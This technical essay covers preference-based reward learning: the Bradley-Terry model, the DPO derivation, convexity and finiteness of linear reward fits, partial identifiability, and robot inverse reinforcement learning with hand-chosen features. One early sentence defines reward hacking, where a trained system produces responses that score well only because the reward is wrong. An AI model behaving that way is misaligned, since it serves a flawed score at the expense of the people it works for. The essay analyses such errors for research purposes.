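# Trading reward-model expressivity for optimization guarantees in learning from preferences

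## Fitting a reward to comparisons, and what convexity guarantees

Learning from preferences trains a computer system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could define a good one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of what developers now call post-training, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

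RLHF relies on a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. A large neural network can represent almost any pattern of scores, but no theorem guarantees that training will find the best one, and a system trained against the network may end up producing responses that score well only because the scores are wrong (reward hacking). A weighted sum of fixed features can represent far fewer patterns, but fitting it is a convex problem, meaning that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Whether that guarantee is worth the reduced flexibility depends on what convexity provides and which errors it doesn't prevent.

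### From comparisons to a trained policy

A preference dataset is a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The comparison itself does not include a score, a reason or a measure of how much better the preferred answer was.

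To get from such choices to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long applied to taste tests and sports results. It assumes that

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 2 corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, or equivalently minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of

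−log σ(gap) = log(1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. In practice, according to Lambert, developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single number.

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to each prompt. Training maximizes the average learned reward minus a penalty:

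E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

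The same paper introduced a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution for any reward r:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. To see why, divide the objective by β and rearrange it. For each prompt it becomes log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and π_r, and that divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only at π = π_r. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

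r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

−log σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))).

DPO minimizes this loss over the comparisons by gradient descent, without generating new text during training. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect comparisons. The proof allows any policy, but in practice the policy is a network of fixed size, which limits the implicit rewards it can represent. Lambert reports that DPO and its relatives remain widely used in leading models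 because they are simple to run.

β has a large effect in both methods. Suppose people prefer y to y' seven times in ten, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y over y' by 7/3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (7/3)^10, or nearly 4,800. A small β can therefore turn a modest error in the reward into a very large error in behaviour.

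### Why a linear reward gives a convex loss

Now let the reward be linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers and stays fixed, so that training adjusts only the weights θ. For comparison i, write z_i for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The reward gap is then θ·z_i, and the loss is

L(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−θ·z_i)).

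This is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out, and its theory is decades old. Differentiating once and then again gives

∇L(θ) = −Σ σ(−θ·z_i) z_i

∇²L(θ) = Σ σ(θ·z_i) σ(−θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, settles the matter. For any direction v,

vᵀ ∇²L(θ) v = Σ σ(θ·z_i) σ(−θ·z_i) (v·z_i)².

Every term is a positive number times a square, so the sum is never negative. The loss therefore curves upward or stays flat along every line through the space of weights, which means it is convex. An optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and its starting point does not affect the loss it can eventually reach.

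A convex loss can be almost flat where the weights are large, and optimization is slow there. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives the same Hessian and bounds its coefficients from below. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, each coefficient is at least 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). This bound is about 0.1 for B = 1 and less than 0.00005 for B = 5.

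### When there is one finite best answer

Convexity alone does not guarantee that a minimum exists or is unique. For example, e^(−t) is convex but keeps decreasing as t grows, so it never reaches a minimum. The preference loss has a unique finite optimum only if the data meet two conditions.

The differences z_i must span the feature space. If they do not, some direction v satisfies v·z_i = 0 for every comparison, and moving the weights along v leaves the loss unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so any weight on the first feature, which they share, fits the comparison equally well.

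The data must also overlap, which means that every nonzero θ ranks at least one pair the wrong way round, not merely as a tie. If θ has length t in a fixed direction, the misranked comparison contributes at least t times its error at unit length, because log(1 + e^s) is greater than s. Under overlap this happens in every direction, at a rate bounded away from zero, so the loss rises without limit far from the origin and has a minimum at a finite distance. Without overlap, if the differences span the space, some direction improves at least one comparison and worsens none. A step in that direction lowers the loss from any finite point, so no finite point can be the minimum.

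Albert and Anderson established this criterion for logistic regression in 1984. In October 2026, Sablica, Hornik and Rusch extended it in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* to a broad family of models, including those for rankings and ordered ratings, and showed that a single linear program can test for overlap. They define overlap only within the span of the differences, which separates the existence of an optimum from its uniqueness. The definition above covers the whole feature space, so overlap already implies spanning, since every pair would tie along any direction orthogonal to every z_i, which overlap rules out. Checking both conditions is still useful because the remedies differ. If the differences don't span the space, the fix is to collect comparisons between responses that differ in new ways, whereas missing overlap may need only more judgements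 of the same kind.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a result by Thomas Cover on how much data is needed for overlap when the labels are coin flips. When the numbers of features and examples are both large, the data are almost surely separable (some set of weights gets every example right) if there are fewer than two examples per feature, and almost surely overlap if there are more. Candès and Sur then prove that, for normally distributed features, a finite optimum needs more examples per feature as the labels become more predictable, with no upper limit. Language models supply many features. In a table compiled by Liu and colleagues, the feature vector has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. By Cover's result, a linear reward on 4,096 features could fit about 8,000 randomly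 labelled comparisons without a mistake. This figure is only a guide, because real features are not normally distributed, but it shows that a linear reward can still overfit.

A ridge penalty guarantees a unique, finite optimum for any data. It adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, for some λ > 0. This adds λ times the identity matrix to the Hessian, so the curvature is at least λ in every direction and the minimum is unique even if the differences do not span the space. The minimum is also finite, even without overlap, because the comparison loss is never negative and the penalty grows with the square of the weights, so the total rises without limit in every direction. However, the penalty biases the estimate by shrinking all weights toward zero. In a direction on which the comparisons carry no information, the penalty, not anyone's preferences, sets the weight to exactly zero.

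### An example: seven wins in ten, and ten in ten

Take two responses to one prompt, compared ten times, and let d be the reward gap between them. If the first response wins seven times, the loss is

7 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 3 log(1 + e^d).

Its derivative is 10σ(d) − 7, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7. The best gap is therefore log(7/3), about 0.85, and the fitted win rate matches the observed one. The three losses provide the overlap, because increasing d fits the wins better but the losses worse.

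If the first response wins all ten times, the loss is 10 log(1 + e^(−d)). At d = 2 it is about 1.27, at d = 5 about 0.07, at d = 10 about 0.0005. It keeps falling and never reaches zero, so the best gap is infinite. Nothing about the true preference need be infinite. If people really prefer the first response 90% of the time, the true gap is log 9, about 2.2, and ten wins in ten will still occur in roughly 35% of such samples. A ridge penalty on d restores a finite answer, but the answer then depends heavily on λ:

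| Penalty λ | Best gap, 7 wins in 10 | Best gap, 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 (win rate 70%) | infinite (100%) |
| 0.1 | 0.81 (69%) | 3.36 (97%) |
| 1 | 0.58 (64%) | 1.63 (84%) |

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, observe that when an iterative fitting procedure hits its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. An infinite optimum can therefore easily be mistaken for a fault in the optimizer. Preference data for language models are prone to this problem because a given pair of responses often receives only one judgement, and one win out of one is as extreme as ten out of ten. DPO's implicit rewards can grow without limit for the same reason. Sharing features across comparisons helps, because a weight that fits one pair must also fit the others. Stopping early also helps, because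 a short run keeps the weights finite where the loss has no minimum. Lambert notes that developers already commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

### Convexity and small size are different properties

Convexity and simplicity can each occur without the other, although the linear reward usually has both.

A table with one free score per response can represent any scoring of the responses it lists, so no reward model is more expressive on those responses. It is also a linear model. Zhu and colleagues remark that it results from giving each response its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for every other. The difference z_i then has one entry of 1 and one of −1, the loss has the form above, and the convexity proof applies unchanged.

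Whether a finite optimum exists depends on which responses beat which. Butler and Whelan credit Lester Ford with the 1957 criterion that the scores are finite unless the responses can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison between them. (A split with no comparisons between the groups also counts.) *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Ford's theorem using a graph with an arrow from one response to another whenever the first beat the second at least once. The theorem then requires that one can follow the arrows from any response to any other. A cruder condition is often easier to check. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), it suffices that the comparisons connect all the responses and that each response in a compared pair beat the other at least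 once. Uniqueness also requires a convention, such as scores that sum to zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

The table cannot generalize. A response outside it has no score, and a language model can produce more responses than anyone could list. The table's drawback is the amount of data it needs, not optimization.

Conversely, even a very small model can have a non-convex loss. Replacing a single weight θ with a product of two weights, θ = ab, doesn't change which rewards the model can represent, but it makes the loss non-convex. For one comparison with z = 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)). It equals 0.31 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

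The choice of loss also matters. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) studies a neuron with a logistic output, which computes the same function as logistic regression. It shows that when the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, instead of the logarithmic loss, the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

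For a neural-network reward with weights w, write g_i(w) for the reward gap in comparison i. The Hessian is now

Σ σ(g_i) σ(−g_i) ∇g_i ∇g_iᵀ − Σ σ(−g_i) ∇²g_i.

The sum on the left is never negative, just as in the linear case. The sum on the right vanishes when the reward is linear in its weights. Otherwise it can have either sign and can outweigh the sum on the left. So a network loses convexity because its output is not linear in its weights. The number of weights doesn't matter, and certain shallow networks even have an equivalent convex formulation. The loss is convex even when the reward is a complicated function of the text, as long as the reward is linear in the trained weights. This is the case when developers freeze a large pretrained model, the backbone, and train only the linear layer on top.

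Statistical guarantees also weaken when the reward is nonlinear. For a linear reward with d features fitted to n comparisons, Zhu and colleagues show that the error in the weights, measured along the directions the comparisons cover, is at most proportional to √(d/n), up to a term for the desired confidence. For a nonlinear reward, they still show that the true weights minimize the loss given infinite data, but their error bound includes a term that depends on how sharply the reward bends as its weights change, and that term does not shrink as n grows. Their proof therefore does not guarantee that a neural network's error approaches zero with more comparisons, although it may still do so.

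### Four sources of error

Statistical learning theory has a standard way of accounting for such trade-offs. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effect of approximate optimization to the older balance between approximation and estimation. Bottou writes the total excess error as the sum of three parts: the error of the best model in the chosen class, the further error from fitting it to a finite sample, and the further error from stopping short of the best fit. Preference learning needs one more part, since the best possible reward function may itself describe people's choices badly. The four sources are then:

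- **Class misspecification.** The true reward lies outside the class of models being fitted, for instance because it depends on a property of the response that no feature measures.
- **Structural misspecification.** No scalar reward reproduces the preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, whatever the model's size.
- **Estimation error.** The comparisons are finite in number, so the fitted reward reflects accidents of the sample, as with ten wins in ten.
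- **Failed optimization.** Training stops at weights that are worse than the best ones available for that class and that data.

Structural misspecification is the least familiar of these. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each of these rates implies a score gap of log(7/3), and the gaps add, so people must choose A over C about 84% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three rates, even if each option has its own score.

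With unlimited data, estimation error disappears, at least for the comparisons that the data cover, but the first two errors remain. These errors concern how well a reward predicts choices between responses in the dataset. Policy training moves toward responses with high learned reward, which may be rare in the dataset or absent from it, and a reward that fits the comparisons closely can still be badly wrong about those responses.

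The convexity guarantee also applies only to fitting the reward model. If the policy could be any probability distribution, the penalized RLHF objective would have a single best policy, given by the formula for π_r. But the policy is a neural network, and optimizing its weights is a nonconvex problem even when the reward is linear. A linear reward can therefore rule out bad local minima in the fitting stage while leaving the reinforcement learning as unstable as before.

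On the textbook view, replacing a large network with a linear reward lowers estimation error, since there are fewer weights to fit, and removes most of the risk of failed optimization in the reward stage. It also increases class misspecification, and it cannot remove structural misspecification, which affects every scalar reward. Its practical value depends on the size of these effects, and in particular on whether the errors it reduces are the ones that cause reward hacking and unstable training.

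## What comparisons can determine about a reward

Even unlimited comparisons can leave several rewards that fit equally well. A better optimizer cannot resolve this, because all of these rewards reach the lowest possible loss. Whether it matters depends on what the reward is for. If two rewards always lead to the same policy, training can use either one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a test. They treat a data source as a function f, which maps the true reward R to everything an observer would see with infinite data, such as the probability of every possible choice. The source's ambiguity consists of the rewards it cannot tell apart, meaning those with the same value of f. They treat the intended use as another function g, for example the one that maps a reward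 to its optimal policies. The ambiguity tolerance of that use consists of the differences between rewards that leave g unchanged. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

### Noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones

Skalse and colleagues study multi-step tasks, in which an agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when action a takes it from state s to state s′. The return of a trajectory (a complete run) is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps after the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. People compare trajectories or fragments of them, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to their returns.

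Potential shaping can change a reward without changing such comparisons. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step, for some function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory, each later state's Φ is added at one step and cancelled at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift equally, so comparisons of complete trajectories don't change. The optimal policies don't change either.

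The table lists the changes to a reward that leave the comparisons unchanged. In all four cases, the reward for steps that never occur in the compared runs can also vary freely.

| What people compare | Noisy choices (Bradley-Terry) | Noiseless choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | No other change | Multiplying by a positive constant; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
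| Complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | The same shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and possibly more |

Noise helps because how often judges choose the lower-reward option reveals the size of the gap in reward. An option that wins 73% of comparisons has a reward about 1 higher, and one that wins 95% has a reward about 3 higher. Noiseless judges would choose the better option every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage relies on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on seeing every pair many times.

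In a fixed environment, noisy comparisons determine the optimal policies, but noiseless ones sometimes do not. This guarantee can fail if the environment changes. If a step was impossible during data collection and later becomes possible, no comparison has constrained its reward.

### Why a constant for each prompt is harmless

A language model that answers a prompt once is a special case in which the prompt is the starting state and the response is a single action that ends the run. Shaping then replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). Since people compare only responses to the same prompt, c can take a different value for every prompt.

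The optimal policy π_r does not depend on c either. In its formula, adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factors cancel. Other uses of the reward do depend on c. A developer who discards every response that scores below zero, or who looks for the prompts with the lowest scores, relies on comparisons between prompts, which the preference data does not include.

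Doubling every reward does not change any noiseless choice, but in the penalized objective it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Noiseless comparisons therefore do not determine how far the policy should move from the reference.

### Three failures of partial return

Most methods that learn from comparisons of short segments of behaviour assume that people judge each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that, under this assumption, there are three settings in which even infinitely many comparisons of all segments of a given length can fail to yield a reward with the right optimal policies.

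The first is noiseless choice. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action earns 0.5 on average, so it is optimal. If the win were worth 9 instead, the risky action would average −0.5 and the safe action would be optimal. In both cases people rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so their comparisons cannot determine which action is better.

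This failure can occur without chance. Suppose an agent can exit directly for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better. If each detour step had a reward of −6, the detour would be worse, but noiseless comparisons of single steps would be identical, because people would still prefer either detour step to the direct exit. Knox and colleagues construct deterministic examples of this kind for any fixed segment length.

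The second failure also affects noisy choices. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the return of all segments of equal length by the same amount, so choice probabilities between them stay the same. If every run from a given state has the same length, the optimal policy also stays the same. But many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal, and in those tasks, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step changes the optimal policy from finishing quickly to never finishing. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward, because they allow fragments of different lengths, including an empty one. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment would show whether the step's reward is positive.

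The third failure occurs when segments are a single step long. Their partial return does not involve the discount factor, so comparisons cannot determine how people weigh later rewards against immediate ones. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications use segments of this length. The missing discount factor does not matter for a single response, since nothing follows it, and the undetermined constant does not matter either. Both matter when rewards learned from single turns are used to train an agent over conversations of varying length. A constant that adds a spurious bonus to each turn, for example, would favour long conversations.

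Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. They prove that comparisons based on regret always determine the optimal policies, with or without noise. In the risky example, people who judge by regret would prefer the risky action even when it happened to lose. The regret model also predicted human choices better in a grid-world delivery task. However, the model assumes that people can recognize optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for tasks beyond their expertise.

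Changing the form of feedback can also remove convexity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the approach of Skalse and colleagues to several objectives, with four possible answers to each comparison. It proves that the likelihood is then non-convex for every choice model that meets its conditions.

### How small errors in the choice model mislead inference

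The results so far assume that people behave exactly as the learner expects. Most research on what happens when they don't comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's actions instead of from comparisons. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the acceptable error depends on what the reward is used for. The usual model assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. If only the optimal policies matter, a learner using this model can still infer a good enough reward from anyone who tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the ranking of all policies matters, the learner can be wrong only about the noise level. The ranking is relevant in practice because training rarely reaches an optimal policy.

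Neither guarantee survives a wrong discount factor, however small the error. To see why, suppose that a person discounts by γ and the learner assumes γ′. The learner's model cannot rule out a shaping term γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless under the true discount factor, but the remainder is a spurious reward for reaching state s′. If the discount factors differ by 0.01, a Φ of 100 creates a spurious reward of 1. Because the data don't limit Φ, even a tiny discount error can produce an arbitrarily large reward error. This is a worst case, and a learner that favours small rewards would be unlikely to choose such a large Φ.

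Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. Their proof uses rewards close to zero, under which people act almost at random regardless of their preferences. They acknowledge that such rewards are unlikely in practice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They show that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can cause a very large error in the reward. But their construction changes behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which real biases are unlikely to do. They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour, if the loss for each observation curves upward at a rate of at least c in every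 direction. In experiments with simulated biases and human demonstrations, small model errors did not produce large reward errors.

The linear preference loss does not meet their condition, which is a strong form of convexity. A single comparison curves the loss only along its own feature difference z_i, so c is zero when there are two or more features. Summing over all comparisons can make c positive only if the differences span the feature space. Hong and colleagues exclude the case where they don't by assuming that the data identify the reward.

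Comparisons can mislead in a similar way. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model but answer at random one time in ten. A learner that doesn't account for the random answers will estimate a true reward gap of 0.5 as 0.45 and a gap of 5 as 2.8, so it will underrate the differences people care about most. If preferences form a cycle, no score can fit them.

### Uniqueness from data and uniqueness by convention

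For a linear reward, the comparisons determine the reward gap θ·v between two new responses only if v, the difference between their feature vectors, is a linear combination of the observed differences z_i. Liu and colleagues suggest either imposing a normalization or interpreting the reward only through the rankings it produces. The second remedy is safe only for pairs that meet this condition, because the comparisons don't determine how other pairs rank.

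A fitting procedure can still return a single answer by adding a constraint. In a table of scores, requiring each prompt's scores to sum to zero is harmless if the comparisons connect all the responses to that prompt, since it then only chooses the constant c(x). If two groups of responses to the same prompt were never compared with each other, one constraint is not enough to give a unique answer. Requiring each group's scores to sum to zero does give one, but it also assumes that the groups are equally good on average, which no comparison supports.

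A ridge penalty also makes the optimum unique, and its effect can be worse. Suppose that a reward has two features, quality and length, and that people care only about quality, so the true weights (θ₁, θ₂) are (1, 0). If quality always equals length in the data, every feature difference has the form (t, t), and the reward gap is (θ₁ + θ₂)t. Even unlimited comparisons determine only that the weights sum to 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit perfectly.

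The ridge penalty selects the shortest weight vector. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (0.5, 0.5). Now consider two responses that break the pattern:

- One has quality 0 and length 4. Its true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 2.
- The other has quality 1 and length 1. Its true reward is 1, and so is its learned reward.

The learned reward is higher for the long, worthless response. With β = 0.1, the policy that is optimal under this reward multiplies the reference odds in favour of that response by e^10, or about 22,000, when it should divide them by the same number. This error occurs even though the loss is convex, the optimum is unique, the true reward lies in the model class and the data are unlimited.

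The answer also depends on the units of measurement. If the length feature uses a unit ten times larger, the same comparisons and the same vanishing penalty lead to the opposite choice:

| Unit for length | Weight on quality | Weight on length, in original units | Score of the long response | Score of the good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten times larger | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
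| Ten times smaller | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 1.00 |

Removing the penalty does not help. Gradient descent from (0, 0) also ends at (0.5, 0.5), because every step moves both weights equally. If it starts at (0, 1), it stays there because those weights already fit. The starting point does not affect the final loss, but here it determines the policy.

A smaller model class can also make the answer unique. If the developer removes the length feature, the data determine that quality has weight 1, which is correct. Removing the quality feature fits the data equally well but gives length the weight of 1 instead. The developer can tell which restriction is right only from prior knowledge.

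In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit. This limits the loss but does not recover the missing information. If both weights must be at least zero, this rule selects the long response, because choosing it loses at most 1 compared with the better option, whereas choosing the good one could lose 3 if only length mattered. Choosing the response with the highest guaranteed score would instead select the good one, which scores 1 under every candidate reward, while the long one could score 0. But that result depends on where zero is set on the scale. If scores are measured relative to the long response, the second rule selects the long response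 too.

### Correlated features in real preference data

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so unlimited data would usually separate them. With finite data, a strong correlation can make them nearly as hard to separate as a perfect one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from a known reward, with weight 1/4 on truthfulness and 3/4 on instruction-following, and trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two. They then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data and on pairs with a negative correlation.

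| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem would be hard to detect with an ordinary test set, since accuracy in the left column falls by less than two points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal conditions.

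In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated people who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness and wrote different kinds of prompts depending on which they judged. When the kind of prompt perfectly matched the goal, three network designs all scored just below 55% on prompts that broke the match. When the match was imperfect, the designs that separated features from goals did better. A better architecture can thus make better use of limited variation in the data, but it cannot replace missing variation.

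Length is a common example of such correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* reviews evidence that preferred responses tend to be longer and that RLHF amplifies this tendency. But removing length from the reward can do harm. In one study the paper describes, two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted longer answers.

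Training a neural network also fixes the reward along undetermined directions, but less predictably. *Helping or Herding? (2023)* compares 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when their pretraining had started from different random seeds. A linear reward with a ridge penalty would give the same answer on every run with the same features and data. That makes training more reproducible, but it also means that disagreement between runs can't reveal an undetermined direction, since repeated runs would agree even on (0.5, 0.5).

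In return, the linear model gives developers a better way to check which judgements are missing, because linear algebra can list every direction that the comparisons leave undetermined. In the example, repeatedly asking people to choose between the long response and the good one would supply the missing information. Under the true reward, they would choose the good one about 73% of the time, and that frequency, combined with the existing data, would determine both weights.

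## Robot learning with hand-chosen reward features

Robotics researchers traded expressivity for guarantees long before anyone trained language models on preferences. An engineer can list and measure the things a good driver balances, such as speed, lane choice and distance from other cars, but can rarely say how much speed to give up for a safer gap. The usual solution was a linear reward, for which the engineer chose the features and an algorithm learned the weights.

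### A linear reward makes the value linear too

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert's reward in state s is θ·φ(s), with k features between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted reward. Since θ is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the sum:

E[Σ γ^t θ·φ(s_t)] = θ·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

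The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations. In driving, one entry might be the discounted time spent in the right lane, and another the discounted number of collisions.

Restricting the reward also restricts the values. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every reward in the class, however differently they behave. If no feature measures how hard a car brakes, for example, no choice of weights can reward smooth braking directly. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in θ. The best achievable value, the maximum of θ·μ(π) over all policies, is convex in θ but generally not linear, and the policy that achieves it can be complicated.

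Linearity also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the true weights. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations. If a learned policy's feature expectations are within ε of μ_E, then for any θ of length at most 1,

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

When the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, a policy whose expected feature totals are close to the expert's is nearly as good as the expert, even if many different rewards would explain the demonstrations. To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between solving a convex problem for the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin and using reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. When the margin falls below ε, some mixture of the policies matches the expert's feature totals to within ε. The number of demonstrations that is enough to guarantee this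 grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

If the true reward is θ·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features miss and |e(s)| is at most e_max, the error changes a policy's value by at most e_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It therefore changes the difference in value between two policies by at most twice that, which bounds the extra loss. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can increase the loss by as much as 2, on a scale where no value exceeds 100. More demonstrations don't reduce this bound, which also depends on the largest error in any state that the learned policy visits, including states that the expert never reached.

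Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced every style, including one in which the driver tried to hit other cars.

### Convex fitting on taxi routes

Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as random as possible. It has the form

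P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z(θ),

where f is the sum of the features along the path. With only two possible paths, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The average negative log-likelihood is log Z(θ) − θ·f̃, where f̃ is the average of f over the demonstrations. Its Hessian is the covariance matrix of f under the model. Variances are never negative, so the loss is convex. This holds when actions have predictable outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation, and they mention that a version that uses limited data better has a non-convex likelihood.

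"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" fitted its model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The remaining fifth of the distance could reflect erratic choices by the drivers or concerns that none of the 22 features measured, and the fitted model treats both as noise.

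### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Demonstrations are hard to give for a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore asked people to compare two trajectories, and had an algorithm design each pair. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe the underlying model, in which a trajectory's reward is θ·φ and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Here φ is a vector of features of the whole trajectory, and θ is a weight vector of length at most 1.

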